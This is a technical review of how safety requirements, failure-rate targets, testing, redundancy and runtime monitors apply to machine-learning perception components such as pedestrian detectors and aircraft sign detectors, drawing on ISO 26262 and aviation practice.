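Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. Nobody can define it in terms of pixels, and even a definition in words leaves unclear cases. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a child on a scooter or a man sitting on the kerb is a pedestrian. In conventional software, a programmer has to choose one definition, which the program applies every time, whereas the people who label pictures for an ML project decide such cases one by one, often without discussing them.

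The training examples are an incomplete specification, so developers have to rely on an assumption about how the model will behave on inputs between them. The National Academies explain that safety depends on assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. For example, developers expect a model trained on pedestrians at 40 and 60 metres to cope with one at 50. This expectation is reasonable, but some learning algorithms have trouble meeting it.

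Labelling mistakes also become part of the specification. If an annotator overlooks a person standing in shadow, that person is missing from the labels, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct. A reviewer can read a written requirement and object to it, but would have to check the images one at a time to find this mistake.

Even careful annotators are inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Web pages are probably harder to categorise than pedestrians, so the figure may not hold for road scenes, but it shows that one person's idea of a category can change within a month. Kulesza and colleagues also built a structured labelling tool that made people more consistent.

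### The semantic gap

Safety engineers write requirements about pedestrians, crossings and rain, while a neural network computes with pixel values. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that participants at the Dagstuhl seminar regarded mapping between the two as an open challenge. Engineers often call this mismatch a semantic gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses the term more broadly, for situations that lack the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do.

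The National Academies illustrate the mismatch with a model that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. They give no source for the story, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a documented case. If most of the bears in the training pictures stand in snow and most of the dogs don't, then "bear" and "snow" fit the examples about equally well. The developers wanted the model to recognise bears, but nothing in the data ruled out recognising snow instead. Test pictures from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same link between bears and snow.

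A pedestrian detector could go wrong in the same way if most of the people in its training pictures were on zebra crossings. Developers can check for a suspected shortcut by changing the backgrounds of test pictures or examining which parts of an image influenced the answer. They can also change the training data to remove the correlation. These methods work best when someone has already identified the possible shortcut. The National Academies say research is still needed on practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, such learning.

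### From a braking goal to a data set

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), from the car-parts supplier Bosch and the University of York, traced one vehicle-level requirement down to the training data. Their example was a hypothetical self-driving car on British roads in daylight and varying weather. They also assumed that people cross only at crossings, which kept the example simple but excluded crashes like the one in Tempe.

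| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | Otherwise the car could hit someone |
| Detector | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on it or within a metre of it | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| Detector | Miss no pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 frames | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
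| Detector | Locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm | The team judged this a sufficient safety margin |
| Data | Draw each box around the whole pedestrian, and at most 10% too large | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the detector meets the 50 cm limit |
| Data | Include a sufficient range of distances, lighting, weather, occlusion and pedestrians | The detector must work throughout the ODD |
| Data | Include pictures that show the effects of wear, such as a scratched lens | The detector must cope with defined component failures |

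The range of pedestrians covers age, size, gait, posture and the number of people in a group. Gauerhof and colleagues point out that the vehicle and detector requirements would also apply to conventional software. Only the 14 data requirements they wrote are specific to ML.

The team wrote down its reasons, so a reader can check them. It arrived at 50 metres by assuming that the car loses 20 km/h of speed every second. At that rate, the car would stop from 60 km/h in three seconds and about 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time only if it did not slow down. The figure is still conservative, because it leaves the car about a second and a half to detect and decide, but the team did not give that as its reason.

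The frame rule has a more worrying gap. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so a limit of 1 miss in 5 frames allows six misses a second, and the wording does not clearly rule out six consecutive misses. The car would travel more than three metres during those six frames, and the next component is only said to ignore changes of a single frame. A limit on successive misses, which Burton recommends considering, would close the gap. A review of the written requirements can catch ordinary drafting problems like these.

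Traceability breaks at the next step, between the detector and the data. An engineer can still trace each data requirement upwards, because it has a stated reason, but no calculation converts "1 in 5 frames at 50 metres" into a number of pictures of people in fog. The data requirement specifies only a "sufficient range". An engineer also has to train and test the model to find out whether a data set that meets all 14 requirements will produce a detector that meets its own requirements.

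The data requirements were still useful. The team compared them with JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. The cameras and their position were suitable, but much else was missing:

- There were no British crossings, and so none of the light-controlled type known in Britain as a pelican crossing.
- Nobody in the videos was running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket, and there were no people with disabilities.
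- Fog was part of the ODD but absent from the data.
- Most pedestrians were very close to the car, although the detector had to find them from 50 metres.

An ML developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed all of this. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that JAAD was insufficient for their purpose.

The link between requirement and evidence was also weak in testing. The team trained a detector on JAAD. Its miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm settings, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The requirement is in metres, so someone would have to work out how many pixels tall a person 50 metres away appears before comparing these results with it. The team could not check the 1-in-5 rule because they lacked software to follow detections from frame to frame.

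### The Apollo assessment

The crossing was an example built for a paper, but *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) applied a similar process to Apollo, the open-source driving software led by the Chinese company Baidu. The assessors examined the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. They described the operating conditions, carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and used fault trees to turn the safety goals for the whole system into goals for its components. From the component goals, they derived separate requirements for the traditional software and the ML parts. They then searched Apollo's published material for design decisions that would satisfy each requirement.

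The design met 38 of the 58 derived safety requirements, including all those on traditional software. The 20 unmet requirements were all specific to ML and made up most of the ML-specific requirements.

The split has limits as evidence about safety. The assessors looked at the design and did not test how the car drives. They could have counted a requirement as unmet because Apollo's developers had done the work but not published it, which seems more likely for training data than for program code. Engineers have also had decades to agree on which design measures satisfy a requirement on ordinary software, so an assessor knows what to look for. They agree much less on what satisfies a requirement on a learned component. The figures may also not hold for versions of Apollo released since 2022.

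### Methods for deriving requirements

Shahbeigi and Hawkins, of the University of York, surveyed what researchers have proposed for this problem. They began with two sets of guidance from their own university. SACE is an eight-stage process for the safety of a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS, which SMIRK's developers followed, is a six-stage process for a learned component. They conclude that neither explains in detail how to write ML safety requirements, judge them or show that they are traceable. Hawkins is the first author of both, which makes the criticism more credible.

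Many of the proposals they reviewed deal with one part of the problem:

- **Partial specification.** Salay and Czarnecki suggested writing down some properties of a concept without trying to define it completely. For example, an engineer can describe a pedestrian as a wireframe of connected, moving limbs. It remains unclear how much of a partial specification is enough.
- **Comparison with people.** Hu and colleagues proposed that if a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the model should too. This gives testers a standard, although people also miss pedestrians.
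- **Data coverage.** Barzamini and Rahimi collect the concepts that matter in a domain, together with their variations, and check how many of them appear in the data set. This was the only work Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that gives words such as "sufficient" something to be measured against.
- **Traceability.** Husen and colleagues combined six modelling techniques, including STPA, and linked their elements in a matrix. They did not explain the reasons for the links, which are what a safety engineer would most want to see.

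Traceability was the weakest area, with few concrete solutions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding a "satisfaction argument" to each link, a written explanation of why the lower-level requirements are enough. This is sensible, but it would not have determined how many pictures of fog Gauerhof and colleagues needed to collect.

The survey does not describe its literature search, so its claims about what is missing are weaker than those of a systematic review. It also attributes the difficulty of full specification partly to ML being non-deterministic. This is wrong because nobody can fully specify a deterministic pedestrian detector either, as the concept of a pedestrian is itself hard to define.

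Other work fills some of the gaps. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that uses STPA to derive requirements for learned perception components and connects them to properties such as the model's performance. The National Academies suggest a way to replace "sufficient" data with a specific amount. Designers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they collect some exploratory data, train a model and plot its accuracy against the amount of data to estimate how much they need to reach a target. The National Academies also recommend that several teams write the data requirements independently, because agreement would suggest that the requirements are valid.

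The accuracy curve is a better guide to how much data to collect than to what data to collect. If nobody thought to include fog, the curve will still level off without it. The committee therefore also wants designers to specify how the data must vary, and says they need new tools to do so. In December 2025, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, by Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, still described gaps that engineers must close before AI-based systems can match the integrity of conventional ones.

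### Vague requirements before machine learning

ML may get too much of the blame for these difficulties. Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, described much the same problem in 2012, and their argument does not depend on ML. Antilock brakes respond to the car's own motion, but a driver assistance system has to interpret its surroundings and predict what other people will do. To act in time, it must rely on assumptions that will sometimes be false. Spanfelner and colleagues considered this weakness fundamental, however much sensors or computing power improved.

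One of their examples is the safety goal "Unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented". Nobody can test this until someone defines "unintended". An engineer might therefore rewrite it to say that the brake must not activate if no obstacle is detected. The new version is testable, but it tests whether braking matched the sensor readings, not whether braking was right. If the radar reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car can brake unnecessarily and still meet the requirement.

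Another example comes from a court case about an airbag. The designers had used a certain level of acceleration to represent an "accident". Other events can produce the same acceleration, and the system could not distinguish them from accidents. The product had a semantic gap even with a simple threshold as its rule.

These examples support the claim that vague concepts caused trouble before ML, as does the crossing example, where the top two levels of requirements would have been the same for conventional software. But ML makes the resulting simplifications harder to inspect. The airbag's designers had written theirs down, so an engineer could read the threshold, work out which harmless events would exceed it, and add another sensor or condition. In a trained detector, the corresponding simplification is spread over millions of parameters, and the developers of the bear classifier did not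 know they had made one.

The Apollo result also suggests that ML makes the problem worse, since all the unmet requirements in that perception system were for its ML components. But this is only one assessment, and the ML and non-ML requirements covered different functions. A fairer test would have one team use hand-written rules and another use a trained model for the same perception task, then compare how far each could trace its requirements. This may no longer be practical for pedestrian detection, because hand-written rules perform too poorly for anyone to want to use them in a car.

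## Failure-rate targets and model error rates

Many requirements on a learned component set a numerical limit, such as the share of frames in which a detector may miss a pedestrian. Safety engineers also set numerical targets, and the National Academies compare the two directly in the summary of their report. They write that the best current computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing ML methods alone cannot close the gap between 97.0% and 99.9999999%.

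That may be true of the most dangerous functions, but the comparison can't show it, because the two figures have different units and the 97.0% probably doesn't measure what most readers will assume.

### Accuracy per image and failures per hour

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), the committee's source for the figure, reported a top-1 accuracy of 84.3% for its best model. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first answer is right. The 97.0% is almost certainly top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. That is reasonable for a benchmark with a thousand categories, many of them similar breeds of dog, but a car has to decide whether to brake based on a single answer.

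Top-1 accuracy has improved since 2019. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best result at close to 91%. The best models' first answer is therefore wrong for about 9 images in 100, three times the rate implied by the committee's figure. Newer models of moderate size score lower. *Deformba* (2026) reports 85.4% for its base model, which is higher than several models with a similar number of parameters.

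An ImageNet score is a proportion of images, whereas the one-in-a-billion target from civil aviation is a rate per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the requirement as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, and notes that the requirement excludes software faults. It also explains why the target is so low. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a probability of about 0.1 of happening at least once, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

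To convert an hourly target into a target per image, an engineer has to know how many images the system processes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a formula for a program that fails as soon as one output is wrong. If the program processes K inputs per hour for t hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure over that time, the permitted probability of a wrong output is

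p = −ln(1 − P) / (K·t) ≈ P / (K·t)

If the target probability of failure over a ten-hour flight is P = 10⁻⁹ and the system processes ten inputs a second, the allowed probability of failure per input is p = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. If each error counts as a failure, a model that processes 30 images a second and gets 3% wrong would fail about 3,200 times an hour. The gap between failure-rate targets and model error rates looks much wider than the National Academies said.

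But this conversion is far too strict for most cameras. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image gets another image a thirtieth of a second later, and on most roads there is usually no pedestrian in view. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between failures per hour, which suit a system that constantly controls something dangerous, and failures on demand, which suit a system that acts only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

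Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, connect the two measures. They describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, they calculate

injuries per hour = events per hour × P(system fails to react) × P(collision) × P(injury)

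where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car cuts in dangerously once every 100 hours, half of all failures to react end in a collision, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. If engineers allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from this cause, the system may fail to react to 3 cut-ins in 100,000. One in 67 million hours and one in 33,000 cut-ins describe the same level of safety.

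### Why hardware gets a probability and software a level of rigour

The aviation target deliberately excludes software faults. Pai explains that in civil aviation, the severity of a failure determines two separate requirements: a quantitative safety objective for hardware, which caps the average probability of the failure, and a development assurance level for software, which sets how thoroughly developers must work to find and correct their mistakes. A more severe failure has a lower permitted probability and requires a higher assurance level.

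This reflects the distinction between random and systematic failures. Butler and Finelli call software reliability meaningless in one sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect, but they accept that its errors appear at random times in use.

Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets wherever engineers treat the other risks numerically. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He showed that engineers can obtain these figures in at least one meaningful case, but doubted that this would be practical in every case. He therefore expected standards not to require them, so a developer who only follows a standard could miss opportunities to reduce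 risk. In 2025, Werling and colleagues still found no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Engineers instead choose a level of rigour and rely on experience from past projects that it works.

A learned component may need both kinds of requirement, and Pai expects future aviation rules to demand them. Rigour helps against mistakes such as a bug in the code that crops the images or a mix-up between data sets. But a team can follow every step correctly and still produce a model that is sometimes wrong. Werling and colleagues make the same complaint about ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers will resolve every error they identify. A pedestrian detector will always make some errors, and improving it only makes them rarer, so somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

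### From a flight-hour target to a single image

Pai shows how to make that decision for a system that warns pilots while an aircraft is taxiing. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of the airport. When the component confirms a sign, the system alerts the crew. The design also includes automatic braking, which Pai leaves out. The target for the network follows in several steps:

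1. The pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves, so an earlier safety assessment had rated a failed alert as "minor", the class for effects such as a slight reduction in safety margins. US guidance permits a minor failure with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree divides this budget among the possible causes. Signs that the learned component misses get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Over the assumed flight time of four hours, that is a tenth of the whole budget.
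3. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the target is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai still calls this a figure per flight, but the rest of the derivation applies it to a single sign.
4. The component gets 12 images in which to confirm a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15 metres per second) and must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. It travels about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and about 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.
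5. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses are therefore enough to lose the sign.

The second step departs from normal practice, because fault trees in aviation usually assign probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai justifies this step by pointing out that even a deterministic model has an error probability.

One unknown remains, the probability p that the network misses the sign in a single image. If misses are independent, the probability of losing a sign is

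P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to leave a margin and requires a p of at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 90% in testing.

The highest allowable p depends on the threshold. It would be 0.17 if 5 detections were enough and about 0.08 if the component needed 7. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different probability distribution and allowed a p of 0.19 with 5 detections. By Pai's formula, a detector with that p and threshold would miss twice as many signs as the target permits. A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and admits that the present requirements are too optimistic without them. The derivation also assumes that the camera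 works and that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign.

A recall of 90% is surprisingly modest, and far below what SMIRK's detector achieved in its easy simulated setting. Under Pai's formula, a recall of 98% would be enough even for a target of one lost sign in a billion. This is reason for suspicion, because the formula gets such tiny probabilities by multiplying larger ones, which is valid only if the misses are independent.

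### Misses that come together

This example is not Pai's. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of the images that contain a sign, and each needs 6 detections out of 12. They differ only in how their misses are distributed.

| How the misses are distributed | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with probability 0.1 in each image | 0.00005 | a quarter of it |
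| One sign in 100 missed in all 12 images, and the other misses independent | 0.01 | 50 times too high |
| One sign in 10 missed in all 12 images, and no other misses | 0.1 | 500 times too high |

An ML developer who reports recall per image would give all three detectors the same score. The third is the extreme case, but something like the second is plausible. If a sign is faded or the sun is behind it, conditions hardly change in 1.2 seconds. To meet the target, a detector can miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000 for reasons that last through the whole approach.

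Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must check the finished component on realistic image sequences, including against the target for whole signs. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the per-image requirement rules out little by itself, since all three detectors in the table meet it. Pai also describes the requirements as a tolerable worst case because random behaviour lies between always right and consistently wrong, but consistently wrong behaviour is surely the case to worry about here.

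Dependence also affects the size of the test set. Pai uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images a tester needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to one in a thousand, so the test requires 26,393 independent images. Twelve images from one approach to one sign are not independent, so a tester might need to film thousands of separate approaches. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could reduce the number of images needed.

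### How much testing a target needs

A tester could instead ignore the images and count failures of the whole system. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough to bring this probability down to 0.05:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The same rule works for demands instead of hours. The table shows the rule applied to four targets. The two car targets are examples from Werling and colleagues, who warn that their numbers are not always realistic.

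| Target | Evidence needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic aircraft failure) | 3 billion hours |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (severe or fatal injuries with human drivers) | 20 million hours |
| 10⁻³ per hour (a supervised car failing to keep its lane) | 3,000 hours |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign (Pai's detector) | 15,000 signs |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly only a thirtieth of those hours in its 30 years of service. Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that rate, testers would wait on average more than a million years for one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

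Faster testing has limited benefits. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to skip. A tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the program. For a detector working on real footage, someone has to label the images.

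Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the trend does not solve the problem either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the mean time to failure nearly quadrupled between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up first, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining a model raises the same difficulty, since it can also introduce new faults.

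None of these arguments depends on ML. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Statistical testing could show whether a sign detector meets Pai's target if the 15,000 signs are representative of those the aircraft will encounter, but it can't show whether any complex software meets the target for catastrophic failures. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw, which were to relax the requirement or to give up proving it by experiment.

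### Redundant sensors and models

The National Academies' own answer to the gap is that a system can fail less often than its components. For example, engineers can add radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to compensate when a camera fails to recognise something.

Werling and colleagues show how much this could help. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two out of three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Because 1,000 encounters are a small sample, the team estimates the failure probabilities slightly higher, at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if two or more sensors fail together, so with independent failures

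P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the team tested only the complete car, it would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design reduces the data it needs by a factor of 100.

The saving depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose some condition blinds two of the sensors at once (a common-cause failure) in one encounter in 10,000. The condition has a 90% chance of not occurring in the 1,000 test encounters, but it makes the braking system fail ten times as often as calculated.

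Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about detecting such dependence by experiment. If a system fails whenever two of its parts fail together, the probability of a joint failure must not exceed the failure probability permitted for the system, so measuring it takes about as much testing as measuring the system directly. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then a thousand times as frequent as independence would predict, but a tester who ran both versions for 100 years would probably not see one.

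In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of the same program ran on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers confirmed this. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments work only with fairly unreliable programs, because reliable ones would not produce enough failures to compare.

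Two trained models could easily share weaknesses. If developers train both on pictures without fog, neither learns what a pedestrian in fog looks like, however different their architectures are. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues summarise were interested in combining several unreliable ML components into a more reliable system. They concluded that researchers still need to work out how to identify the causes of failure that components share, and warned against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar.

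Sensors of different types share fewer weaknesses, but still some. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and, by making the road slippery, lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Werling and colleagues warn that treating the two effects as independent could underestimate the risk. Their example, a traffic-jam system, removes this common cause by excluding rain from its operational design domain (ODD).

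Their way of finding other shared causes is to run designed experiments on a test track. In a worked example with simulated data, a team varies four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a car cutting in. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs, the team finds no effect from the other car's angle. Testing every combination in 96 runs shows that the angle matters, but only at high speed. Even a factor with a weak effect belongs in the risk model if it affects several sensors. This approach is more promising than waiting for joint failures, but an engineer has to think of a factor before testing it.

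Adding sensors does not fix faults in the software that combines their data. In Tempe, Uber's car had detected the woman it hit in good time, so an extra sensor feeding the same software would probably not have helped.

### Runtime monitors and conventional safeguards

Engineers can also add a safety monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is about to violate a safety property and, if so, triggers a corrective action. Ferreira and colleagues explain that designers keep monitors simple so that they can be highly reliable. In their example, a mobile robot in a factory must not collide with people. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. It doesn't have to identify the obstacle, so the robot's learned components can make mistakes without anyone getting hurt.

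The same idea is harder to apply to automated driving. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would make the car nearly useless. A camera provides the missing information, but then the monitor's designer has to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is the problem that led to the use of ML.

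The seminar participants reached similar conclusions. They thought it unlikely that engineers could design rule-based monitors for every ML component, and they worried that monitors might over-constrain the system. A monitor could use ML, but this would make it harder to argue that the whole system is safe. They also had no settled answer for what the system should do when the monitor and the component disagree. Their suggestions included comparing both with a detailed map, and checking whether detections are consistent over time and physically plausible. A plausibility check can reject a detection of a pedestrian who appears to jump ten metres between frames, but it can do little if the detector never registers the pedestrian.

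Another type of monitor estimates when the model is likely to be wrong. The National Academies suggest that a component could report its uncertainty for each input, so that the system uses only answers with low uncertainty. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw scores are not enough. Many researchers instead try to detect inputs that differ from the training data, such as a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs. Because a model can handle an unfamiliar input safely and fail on a familiar one, Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong answers they catch. The National Academies add that novelty detection works only if the training data vary in all the important ways, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

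Conventional safeguards work best when they don't depend on perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. The driver could not control a sudden, extreme steering movement, which gets the strictest rating, ASIL D. A simple limit on the steering force prevents it and needs no perception. The driver can correct the milder mistakes that remain, so a target such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours may be enough, and field tests can demonstrate that the system meets it. The system is acceptably safe even though the component errs regularly.

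This solution depends on the driver, and Werling and colleagues say that the separation no longer works once the driver is allowed to look away. The components that recognise a dangerous situation then have to meet strict requirements too. Pai's modest target also depends on people. The assessment rated a missing alert as minor because the pilots were already looking out for the signs. If the aircraft taxied without pilots, a missed sign would be more serious and its permitted probability would be lower.

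The seminar participants thought non-AI functions could reduce the risk in controlled settings such as factories, but that this would be hard to extend to more open environments. In every industry represented, particularly aviation, they saw safeguarding ML components with classical ones as a way to gain confidence. They also expected this to lose much of the benefit of ML, because a trained model is valuable for handling situations nobody wrote rules for, and a rule-based safeguard may not detect that the model has handled them correctly.

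## Fitting model development into the safety lifecycle

A safety engineer has to show more than error rates and safeguards, because ISO 26262 also prescribes how teams develop software, with more rigour at higher ASILs. Part 6 of the standard recommends techniques for each phase of development. These techniques were intended for programmers, so an ML team has to work out what a technique such as code review could mean for a model whose behaviour is learned rather than programmed.

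### What the software phases require

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked whether each Part 6 requirement still makes sense for a learned component. The table compares the main demands of the lifecycle with ordinary ML practice.

| Phase | What the lifecycle requires | What an ML team usually has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | a complete specification of each software unit | a data set and a target metric | a specification to check against |
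| Design and coding | rules that keep code simple and readable | a network design and a training script | rules that make a trained model readable |
| Code review | people who read the implementation and look for mistakes | millions of parameters | anything a reviewer could read |
| Unit testing | an assessment of every failed test | an error rate | a reason for each failure |
| Coverage | a measure of how much of the code the tests ran | at best, a list of the conditions in the data | an agreed measure for the model |
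| Independent verification | a check by people outside the development team | held-out data, often chosen by the developers | separate people and data |
| Change control | an analysis of what each change affects | a retrained model | a way to predict what retraining alters |

Code review is much less effective for machine-learning components. Reviewers can read the training script and the code that crops the images, but they learn nothing from reading seven million parameters. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any other choice in the safety case. A reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian classifier even without a specification, because people already know what a pedestrian is. However, more capable models are usually harder to read.

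Most unit-testing methods carry over to machine-learning models. A tester can check a model's interfaces and memory use as usual, or inject faults by changing parameters at random. Failed tests are harder to handle. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as making every failed unit test serious at every ASIL, because programmers can fix any error they know about. SMIRK's detector was very good, but it still made 902 errors on its internal test data. A team that followed the standard literally would have to investigate all 902, and it could not fix them one at a time. Salay and Czarnecki also want testers to check why a test passed, since a model can label a bear correctly by recognising the snow behind it.

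Coverage measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the code. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that ran, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, such as the "yes" and "no" of an IF. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter and requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. A neural network's code is mostly multiplications and additions, so a single picture can run nearly all of it. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. But no requirement corresponds to a single neuron, so it is unclear what a tester learns from activating one.

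Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard depends on having a specification and a readable implementation. For each ASIL a, they calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summed over all methods m

where C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the usable shares were:

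| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation, a combination Salay and Czarnecki did not score. A component that lacks both can't use more of the methods than one that lacks only one of them, so the usable shares are at most 26% and 52%.

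### How many techniques still apply

Later papers cite several figures from this research that are easy to mix up. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts 75 techniques in Part 6. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki assumed that developers would use ML only for single software units and that programmers would still write the architecture connecting them. Their charts cover the 34 techniques for single units, sorted into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that make sense only for program code. About 40% of these 34 fell into the last group, including the rule against using one variable name for several things.

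Henriksson and colleagues then narrowed the list to the techniques that matter most at ASIL D.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 75 | techniques in Part 6 |
| 83 | the same techniques plus, it seems, eight coding guidelines, in Salay and Czarnecki's later count |
| 34 | those of the 75 that concern single units |
| about 40% | the share of the 34 that cannot apply to a learned component |
| 27 | those of the 34 that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D |
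| 7 | those of the 27 that would apply after adaptation |

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, write that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to ML models, without saying that the figure covers only the 34 methods for single units. Forty per cent of 34 is about 14, less than a fifth of all 75 methods. That smaller share would be misleading too, because it assumes that the architectural methods still apply. If one model did everything from the camera to the steering wheel, there would be no programmed architecture to apply them to. Salay and colleagues advised against such end-to-end models for this reason.

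The figure of seven can be misleading in the other direction, because some of the remaining 20 techniques do not apply at all. The classification also involves judgement. Henriksson and colleagues list back-to-back testing, which compares a design model with the code made from it, among the techniques to adapt, but Salay and Czarnecki consider it inapplicable. All the counts refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which was replaced by a second edition in 2018.

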